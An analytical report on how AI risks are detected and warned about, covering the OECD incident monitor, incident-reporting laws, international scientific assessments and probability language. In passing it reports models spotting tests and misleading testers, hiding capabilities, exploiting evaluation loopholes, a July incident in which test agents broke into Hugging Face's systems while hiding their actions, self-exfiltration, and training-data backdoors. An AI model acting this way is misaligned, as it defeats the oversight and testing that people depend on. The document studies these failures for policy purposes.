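The Observatory's nearest thing to an alarm is its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which runs every day and is almost entirely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process it has used since November 2024:

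1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The Monitor takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads summaries of the rest and sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models then classify each article about an event, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if the summary suggested an incident.
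4. A third model, o3-mini, uses three articles from prominent outlets to write a title and summary and to fill in details such as the country and type of harm.
5. The software checks whether the event is already in the database. It turns each summary into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction with the formula (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which gives 1 for a perfect match. The third model then looks at the ten closest entries and decides whether any belong with the new one.
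6. The entry appears on the public website, with a note that AI generated the text.

Each run of the software covers events from one to four days earlier. Few other bodies that monitor AI publish so quickly. But the software will probably record an article that appears after the fourth day as a separate event, and it writes each summary only once, when it adds the entry. If investigators find weeks later that an apparent malfunction was an attack, the original entry may not show it.

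### How many incidents?

On 16 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards, up from about 16,133 on 30 June, an average increase of about 21 a day. The methodology page gives two other daily averages, 10 and 30. Some of the increase may come from old events, because the OECD has been reclassifying its earlier entries with a new method.

The editors of the AI Incident Database, by contrast, added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or fewer than two a day (Atherton, 2026). The two collections differ more than tenfold in their counts, largely because they have different rules for what to include and how to find it. Atherton cautions that some of the new entries concern older events, and that the editors' searches can produce clusters. This batch included a cluster from Kosovo, which someone looking only at a map might mistake for a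 local wave of AI failures.

Both collections also depend on what journalists choose to cover. TIME attributes part of the rise in incidents to greater media attention. The OECD tries to correct for this by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has declined. But the share can mislead too, because it falls whenever AI news grows faster than incidents. For example, if a stock market boom doubles AI news from 1,000 events to 2,000 while incidents rise from 50 to 80, the share falls from 5% to 4%.

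The same problem affects the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage and others are losing it. A theme's share may shrink because the harm has become rarer or because editors no longer find it new.

The automatic labels also introduce errors. In June the OECD site listed as a hazard a camera system that helps lifeguards at German swimming pools spot people in danger of drowning. The software's explanation was that the system could plausibly prevent harm, or cause it by failing. It also classed a Mexican student project to predict forest fires as a hazard. The severity field showed only whether an entry was an incident or a hazard, so the swimming pool cameras had the same rating as the Dutch military's unmanned weapons. Better language models might avoid some of these mistakes,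 but the definition makes them likely, because almost any useful machine could plausibly do harm if it failed.

Incidents that companies keep to themselves are a more serious gap for frontier AI. Australian officials also did not disclose the June break-in at their health data portal until September, so the Monitor could not have alerted anyone before then, however quickly it processed the story. The OECD accepts that reported incidents are only some of those that occur, and is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

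### Has the Observatory ever raised an alarm?

The Observatory is not publicly known to have issued an alert to governments. It publishes papers, data and the Monitor's entries, which the OECD asks people not to report as the OECD's official views. In June the Monitor was described as a monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources, but by November the website was using a more modest label, "media discourse monitor".

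The Monitor does record other people's warnings. In November it logged one from Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and other experts, who told a summit in Dublin that AI could become uncontrollable within three years. The entry appeared near one about a robotics company's chief executive who had borrowed company money to buy a house. A minister's adviser reading the list would have had to judge which entry mattered more without guidance from the Monitor.

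Part of the explanation is that the OECD works by agreement among its members. Government delegates first discussed a working definition of an AI incident in November 2022, and the responsible committee approved the final paper in March 2024. Sixteen months is acceptable for agreeing on a definition, but a warning would have to come much faster. But consensus can't be the whole explanation, because the OECD regularly publishes economic forecasts and tells individual governments what it thinks they are doing wrong. It could do something similar for AI if its members gave its staff the task. The Monitor's data would be more useful if somebody wrote a short assessment of them each month.

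### What developers must report

Developers can see many failures that never reach the news. In the EU, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. The Act says only that they must do so "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

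- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cyber security breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. If the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, as noted in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

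As a source of warnings, the code is weak in how it treats near misses. It requires companies to report patterns of near misses only when they are probably connected to a serious incident, and even then the first report need not mention them. Suppose a company takes a week to realise that its model was behind a breach. The AI Office should hear of the breach by day 12, but might not learn about earlier near misses until the first update is due on day 40. If the near misses never lead to a serious incident, this part of the code does not require the company to report them.

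The Commission has also drafted guidance on a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission observes that evidence of what led up to an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices the incident. It therefore wants companies to keep such records continuously, though under these rules most of the records stay with the company.

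California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office is a promising recipient because it already runs a warning centre, staffed day and night, for earthquakes, fires and other emergencies.

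The law's definition of an incident is less promising, because loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke into a hospital's records and hurt nobody would not qualify on that ground. One other category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries could reveal dangers that tests shortly before release would miss.

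The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it does not have to. From 2027 it must publish an anonymized yearly summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will also publish a yearly report.

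### The voluntary American practices

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop in May 2026, distinguished formal notification to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. The guidance that followed in October mainly concerns this exchange.

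It contains ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. They should assume that agents will find gaps in their security and keep logs that an agent cannot alter. When an agent misbehaves, they should shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. They should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and make any reports the law requires. After that, they can voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to the US centre and the NSA, with an explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

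This is the only American arrangement described here that routinely requests reports of near-misses, and it is also the one companies are freest to ignore. The passage of the White House's AI Action Plan behind this work, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), is about limiting the damage once systems fail, which good incident response can do without warning anyone of the next failure.

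| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Must anyone pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No set duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, to the Commission, immediately |
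| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, but it may; yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report; no known duty for urgent cases |
| US practices, October 2026 | Organisations training or testing agents | The US centre and the NSA | None | No |

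Article 73 is the only rule in the table that obliges the recipient to pass on an urgent report. The national authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days. But the article covers high-risk systems, and the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) leaves incidents with the most capable general-purpose models to the separate duty in Article 55. The EU has also postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so the duty to pass on reports has little practical effect for now.

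Aviation shows that voluntary reports can produce warnings. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally does not punish people for unintentional errors they report promptly. When a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA's staff alert whoever can fix it, though they cannot order a repair.

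The US centre could do the same for AI, since it too lacks regulatory powers. But the October practices offer companies no comparable protection. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. They suggest that companies have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay privileged. A company that follows this advice may send the government an edited account, or none. If several companies reported similar near-misses in the same month, the practices would not require the centre to connect the reports and alert the White House.

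## International expert assessments

Evaluations, trend data and incident reports each cover part of the danger from frontier AI, so someone has to judge what they show together. Two international groups of scientists do this publicly, one for the International AI Safety Report and one for the United Nations. Their expert assessments describe what the research as a whole shows, where specialists disagree and what is still unknown, while governments decide how to respond.

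A warning body might phone a minister about a single worrying result the same day, while assessors would first look for other studies that confirmed it. The assessors' conclusion would be more reliable but would arrive later.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

The governments at the Bletchley summit wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how it can go wrong. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work and set out the procedure in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). As chair, Bengio has unusual power, since he appoints the writers and makes the final decision on scope and content, including wording. An advisory panel of government nominees comments on drafts and should meet at least twice for each report. If its members can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can add their view in a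 footnote or appendix.

The rules also forbid policy recommendations. They still allow warnings, because a finding that a model is dangerous is not a recommendation. The latest edition has a long chapter on how well different safeguards work, which is about as far as Davis wanted warning analysts to go. A minister can learn the options from it, but not which ones the writers think are urgent.

Britain wrote these rules for the first report, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same arrangement for the second. The chair and a writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed the draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

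The advisory panel for the second report had nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States had no nominee. Panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list. Canada's nominee, for example, was its chief science adviser, who can speak to ministers directly. The American absence is a serious gap because the US government has more influence over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than any other government.

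The secretariat for the second report consisted of nine people at UK AISI and five at Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they chose a long-term international home. They are not known to have done so. The British part of the secretariat presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with the rest of UK AISI in July 2026, though no separate announcement is known. The secretariat has no vote on the content, but a department that serves the Prime Minister is an awkward host for a report meant to be independent of governments.

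### Why a yearly report was not enough

The series began with an interim version in May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed to it, as Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues record in *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The British government had planned the full version for the last quarter of that year, but it appeared on 29 January 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* had added shorter "key updates" by October of that year because, as Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first, AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". That update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered capabilities and the risks that follow from them. In a year, the 50% time horizon of the best models had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours. Several developers had added safeguards to their newest models as a precaution against their use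 in making weapons. In a few laboratory studies, models had recognised that they were being tested and misled the people running the test.

A second update, on safeguards, followed on 25 November. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's protections about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could plant a hidden flaw for an attacker to use later. The number of companies with a published plan for managing severe risks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources points out in *Second key update* (2025) that outsiders find it difficult to check whether companies keep to these plans.

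The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed, and they used evidence published before December 2025. The newest studies in it were therefore about two months old on the day of publication. If a capability doubles every *D* months, evidence that is *A* months old understates it by a factor of

2<sup>A/D</sup>

If a measure such as the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.4 during a two-month delay before publication. A yearly report with the same delay relies on 14-month-old evidence just before the next edition, and by then the measure has grown by a factor of about 11. One update after nine months reduces this worst case to about 7, while an update every three months would reduce it to 2.4. Danger does not necessarily grow at the same rate as such measures.

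The timing was worse than the number of publications suggests. Nothing appeared for almost nine months after the first report, and then two updates and a new report came out in less than four months. No further update is known between February and the end of November 2026, although that period included Mythos Preview and the summer's incidents with AI agents. The February edition was still on show at Daystar University in Kenya in September, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. The edition's evidence was by then at least nine months old.

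Length is another obstacle. The February report runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, published the day the report was released. The section on biological and chemical weapons starts on page 64, and the section on loss of control starts on page 76. An executive summary gives each risk a short paragraph, so a busy minister would see them all mentioned. But the paragraph on loss of control is about as long as the one on jobs, and the layout doesn't show which risks need attention this month.

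### The United Nations panel

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments to which the panel reports. The panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. It covers seven areas, including the science of AI, jobs, security, human rights and child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). According to Mila, the co-chairs presented it as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. The next yearly report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

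The launch showed how an assessment can become more like a warning. Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, then told governments "Do not wait", according to the UN (2026). It is sensible for scientists to keep to the evidence and a senior official to make the appeal, as happened here, but this depends on having an official who wants to make it. Guterres also did not say what governments should do first.

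Bengio's two projects differ in scope. He and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 safety report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first report had covered. The UN panel kept a much broader remit. A broad yearly report is useful to a government with few AI experts of its own, but it has less room for an urgent finding about one danger because it must also cover six other areas.

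### The comparison with the IPCC

Both bodies are modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. In a press release announcing the rules for the safety report, the UK government said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them. But the rules leave out the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which scientists write the full report and government delegates then approve its summary line by line. The delegates work by consensus, with the authors present to resist wording that the evidence does not support.

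| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say on wording | The chair | The panel's experts | Governments, line by line, for the summary |
| Main cycle | About a year | One year | Five to eight years |
| Shorter outputs | Two key updates in 2025 | Thematic brief in September 2026 | Special reports |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Receive the findings at the Dialogue | Approve the outline and the summary |

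In 2021 every IPCC member government approved, line by line, a summary that called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". After that, none could easily disown the finding or claim that its officials had not seen the evidence. No government has approved the International AI Safety Report in this way, and its opening pages state that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

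Even the IPCC's special reports, which cover single topics between the main assessments, are slow by the standards of AI. Governments asked for the report on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015, and the IPCC published it in October 2018. Over those 34 months, a capability that doubled every four months would have grown more than 300-fold. Climate scientists can accept such a delay because their main conclusions rarely change much in three years.

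Some options fall between these extremes. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council that could amend a report's wording, with a two-thirds majority for each change. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. This was meant to win political support without giving any single government a veto. But voting on every amendment would still take time, and a large enough group of governments could soften a finding that embarrassed them.

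Government approval works especially badly for urgent findings. If an American or Chinese company's model had caused the problem, officials from that country would help decide the wording of the finding. A body could avoid this by asking governments to approve its yearly summary and leaving urgent briefs to the scientists.

### Could either body issue an urgent finding?

The 2024 rules do not prevent Bengio from publishing a five-page safety update on a single danger. He would decide on the wording, and the rules set no minimum time for review. He and his colleagues have already created a shorter format, the key updates, when they saw a need for one. But the rules do not specify when he must use it, and neither of the 2025 updates responded to an emergency. The safety report is not known to have issued an urgent finding.

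The report is also limited by its reliance on published research, which means it omits any danger known only to a company or a government institute until somebody publishes it. For example, UK AISI staff help run the secretariat, but an update in March 2026 could not have cited the institute's faster cyber doubling time, which was still internal, unless the institute had agreed to publish it early.

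Bengio also often speaks for himself. In his February interview with Transformer, he said that progress in AI was still much faster than progress in managing its risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He then argued for an international agreement, speaking as a researcher and not as chair. This protects the report's neutrality, but it also means that his plainest advice lacks the authority of the hundred or so scientists behind the report.

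The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, without waiting for its next yearly report. The brief covers an incident that July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, the panel had planned to produce such briefs from the outset. To save time, it released the text as an "advance unedited version", the UN's term for a document that has not yet been formally edited.

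In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the Hugging Face incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned could together lead people to lose control of an AI system: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let the system do so. The panel saw neglect of basic cyber security as the immediate lesson, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. People had stopped this incident, but the panel did not take that as assurance that they could stop one involving more capable agents.

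This seems to contradict the February safety report, in which Bengio and his colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Part of the difference is in the definitions. In February, "loss of control" meant that AI was operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which did not happen at Hugging Face. The UN panel used the term much more broadly, for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A minister who read both could not easily tell how much of the change over seven months was in the danger and how much was in the wording. Bengio led both groups, so he is well placed to clear up the confusion.

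The September brief counts as a warning because the panel judged that worse could follow and told governments while they could still act. It is a fairly weak warning, because the panel explicitly did not predict a severe loss of control and is not known to have given a probability or named an official who should respond. The panel also did not say in its announcement who had approved the brief, so it is unclear whether the co-chairs could issue one alone or would need all 40 members to agree.

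The brief came out about ten weeks after the break-in and less than four weeks after OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts of it. That is quick for a UN body, but world leaders were arriving in New York that week for the General Assembly, which gave the panel a good audience and may have influenced the date. It is unclear whether the panel would have moved as fast after an incident in January, with no summit approaching.

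## Scientific caution and estimative judgement

In its September brief, the UN panel warned that people might fail to stop a more capable AI system, but it is not known to have said how likely that was. Many scientists would call this proper restraint, since nobody has measured the probability. Intelligence analysts would expect an estimate anyway, because governments have to prepare before anyone can prove what will happen. Such an estimate, called an estimative judgement, states a probability or level of confidence about something not yet proven.

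### Why scientists hold back

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. In a case against California's air regulator, a lawyer for car makers asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He could not, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations with glaciologists. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) attributes their public silence to reticence, the tendency of scientists to understate or delay a conclusion until the evidence is strong.

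Hansen thought scientists had reason to be reticent. When John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, colleagues seemed to treat those who called him alarmist as more authoritative. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund Hansen's research after he published a paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. These are Hansen's own recollections, and he conceded that he could not prove his case.

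In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues examined studies that compared past climate projections with what happened, and found a pattern they called "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperatures rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, near the top of the projected range. In 2007 summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank far faster than the IPCC's models had simulated.

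The exceptions included the IPCC's first report, from 1990, which predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed, and its later statements on hurricanes, which were close to those of other experts. The comparisons are good evidence that the IPCC had not generally exaggerated, but weaker evidence that it was biased towards caution, because several used overlapping data and most covered only a decade or two. Models that lacked some of the relevant physics could also have produced low projections, even if the scientists using them were not overly cautious.

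The IPCC's 2007 report is a clearer example of caution. The IPCC knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than its models predicted. It still left out any future acceleration in ice flow and published a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century. It could have used rougher methods or presented the figures as a probable lower limit. The IPCC explained the omission, but many news reports said that scientists now expected a smaller rise.

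Hansen offered a rough estimate of what they had left out. He supposed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade. Over nine decades that comes to

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm

or about 5 metres. He admitted that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time. The estimate may turn out far too high, but a coastal planner could see the assumption behind it and check it against new measurements every few years.

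### Words for odds

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, what odds those words meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

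*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) proposed a scale of five probability bands, each with its own phrase. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important dangers whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify it with words such as "serious" or "distinct". Colleagues he called "poets" replied that the scale gave language a false precision, and that many readers would miss the distinctions anyway. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" but much less about other terms. The poets won the argument at first, and the agencies did not adopt Kent's scale.

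The United States and Britain now both have official scales for expressing probability. The American scale is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The British scale, the "probability yardstick", is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts.

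| Kent, 1964 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
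| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |

British analysts use words for probability instead of exact percentages so that readers do not take a judgement to be more precise than it is. PHIA also discourages sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", in which the writer hints at a judgement without making one. Such sentences are common in writing about AI risk. The method can also be used in public. Defence Intelligence, which developed the first British yardstick in the early 2000s, has used this language in public updates on the war in Ukraine.

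Both countries separate likelihood from confidence, meaning how well supported an estimate is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who has never seen the coin and suspects a trick might give the same estimate with low confidence. A minister should expect the second person's estimate to change more when new evidence arrives. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

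The rule has not ended the confusion. According to a paper from the US National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released five years later, agencies still defined confidence differently and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. A confidence scale can help readers understand analysts' judgements, but it can't make those judgements correct. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes included confidence levels, without explaining them.

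### What AI assessments say about likelihood

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the future in several ways. For the pace of AI progress, it presents four OECD scenarios, which range from a standstill to rapid acceleration by 2030. It calls all four plausible and reports little agreement among experts about which is most likely. The scenarios help a government imagine what it might face, but "plausible" here, like Kent's "possible", gives no estimate of likelihood. American analysts who set out alternatives should also name the signs that would make each one seem more or less likely.

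For some questions Bengio and colleagues do give probabilities, which they take from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. Specialists in AI forecasting put the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years at 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, put it at 8%, but their estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects better than human researchers. This is useful to a minister, who can watch for AI reaching that level.

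The writers also projected how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability. That length was about half an hour and had been doubling every seven months. If this continued, they wrote, AI would handle tasks lasting several days by 2030. But METR's data since 2024 already pointed to a doubling time nearer four months at 50% reliability. Going from half an hour to 16 hours, or two working days, takes five doublings. AI would get there in late 2028 if each doubling took seven months, and in the summer of 2027 if each took four. By giving a range of dates, the writers could have warned governments that they might have much less time.

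The executive summary, the part that a minister is most likely to read, omits most of the probabilities. It gives no numerical probability for any of the harms it covers and defines no levels of confidence. It states that whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI "remains uncertain". It also states that AI will "likely" automate many office tasks, but does not define "likely", which means at least 66% in IPCC reports and can mean 55% to a British intelligence analyst.

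UK AISI describes its measurements more precisely than the dangers they suggest. In September it said that unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra outside a simulation were "possible". That word would fit Kent's rule if the institute had meant that it could give no odds.

The directors' November letter is harder to interpret. According to press accounts, they were highly uncertain but believed that AI could outrun human control. In Kent's vocabulary, "we believe" means a probability of about 75%, and "could" means only that something is not impossible. The prime minister might reasonably have read the sentence as a warning that loss of control was likely, or only that it was possible.

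PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* states that British analysts who assess intelligence from all sources must use the yardstick. No known rule extends this requirement to UK AISI's technical staff, although the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which also houses PHIA. The institute could adopt the yardstick with very little effort.

### One finding written twice

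In the February report, Bengio and colleagues noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They concluded that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". An intelligence analyst might write the finding differently. The following version is an illustration, and its numbers and its dissenters are invented:

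Within the next 12 months, at least one leading developer is likely (55–80%) to discover, after releasing a model, a dangerous capability that its earlier tests missed. We call a capability dangerous if the developer's own safety policy requires extra safeguards for it. We have low confidence in this judgement because it relies mainly on laboratory studies and few developers publish what their tests missed. Two of our ten contributors put the probability below 30%. We would raise our estimate if another developer caught a model hiding an ability during tests. We would lower it if outside testers repeated several companies' tests and found nothing new.

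The rewrite adds a deadline and an event that outsiders could check. It also shows that some contributors disagreed and identifies what news should change the estimate. A minister could use this version to decide whether to pay for more testing after release, while the original would only alert her to a problem with the tests.

The rewrite is also riskier. The probability band might reflect little more than ten people's impressions, and newspapers would probably quote "likely" and leave out "low confidence". If developers don't disclose what they discovered, a correct judgement would look like a false alarm. The original sentence is easier to defend because it is almost impossible to prove wrong, but that also makes it harder to learn from.

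### From the evidence dilemma to an estimate

The argument for estimates starts from what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may adopt measures that do not work and then find them hard to remove, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The argument runs as follows:

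1. Governments have to choose what to do before the evidence is conclusive, and waiting is one of the choices.
2. The best choice usually depends on how likely the harm is.
3. A minister therefore relies on some estimate of likelihood, even if nobody has stated it.
4. Specialists can make a better estimate than the minister can make alone.
5. Defined terms convey that estimate better than loose ones.
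6. Specialists should therefore state their estimates in defined terms, unless doing so would cause greater harm.

It is hard to dispute that waiting is a choice, because companies keep releasing models while governments think. The second premise follows from the cost-loss threshold, but it has exceptions. For example, a hospital should install security updates whether the chance of an AI-assisted attack is 10% or 60%. Estimates are most useful for expensive precautions, such as delaying a model. The third premise holds even if a minister follows a fixed rule, such as requiring every new model to pass certain tests, because whoever wrote the rule had to judge that the danger was great enough to justify the tests.

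The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters to predict AI scores on three well-known benchmarks in mid-2025. The specialists gave the actual results probabilities of about 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters gave them 7% to 20%. The specialists put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

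The institute reported in 2026 that the median expert still seemed to underestimate progress substantially. One of its forecasts, which Bengio and colleagues quote, gave AI an even chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 98% of the benchmark's hardest set of problems, which Epoch AI had since corrected.

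This record is poor, but it does not refute the fourth premise. The specialists did better than the generalists, and few ministers would have done better than either. Still, a minister should ask whether past forecasts were too high or too low before relying on new ones. AI has also improved unusually fast in mathematics, and people who underestimate test scores may still overestimate the resulting harm.

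Kent's colleagues gave answers ranging from 20% to 80%, which is strong evidence for the fifth premise. The trouble with confidence levels shows the premise's limit, because readers who have not learned the definitions will supply their own. Printing the percentages next to the words, as in the illustration above, is a simple way to reduce this problem.

### The cost of being wrong

Whether estimates cause greater harm depends partly on what happens when they are wrong. In January 1992 NASA scientists measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused them of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then promised not to issue another press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell", as Brysse and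 colleagues recount.

The scientists understood the chemistry, and a severe loss of Arctic ozone did occur in 2011. If they had estimated the probability of an ozone hole and explained that it depended on continued cold, fair-minded critics would have had less to complain about. NASA's new policy would have reduced false alarms mainly by making its warnings late.

False alarms can lead to deaths. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that more people died in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio, a fairly large difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They allowed for other differences between tornadoes, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the data did not capture.

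AI bodies can't assume that an extra warning does no harm. But warnings about frontier AI are rare and often go to officials who can ask questions, unlike tornado warnings, which are frequent and call for whole towns to take shelter. A warning that states a probability should also damage trust less than one that doesn't, because someone who hears "20%" should expect nothing to happen four times out of five.

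Unwarranted reassurance can be just as harmful. A commission of experts met in the Italian city of L'Aquila on 31 March 2009, after months of small tremors had frightened residents. In a television interview that day, a civil protection official said that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives said that some victims would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor but had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

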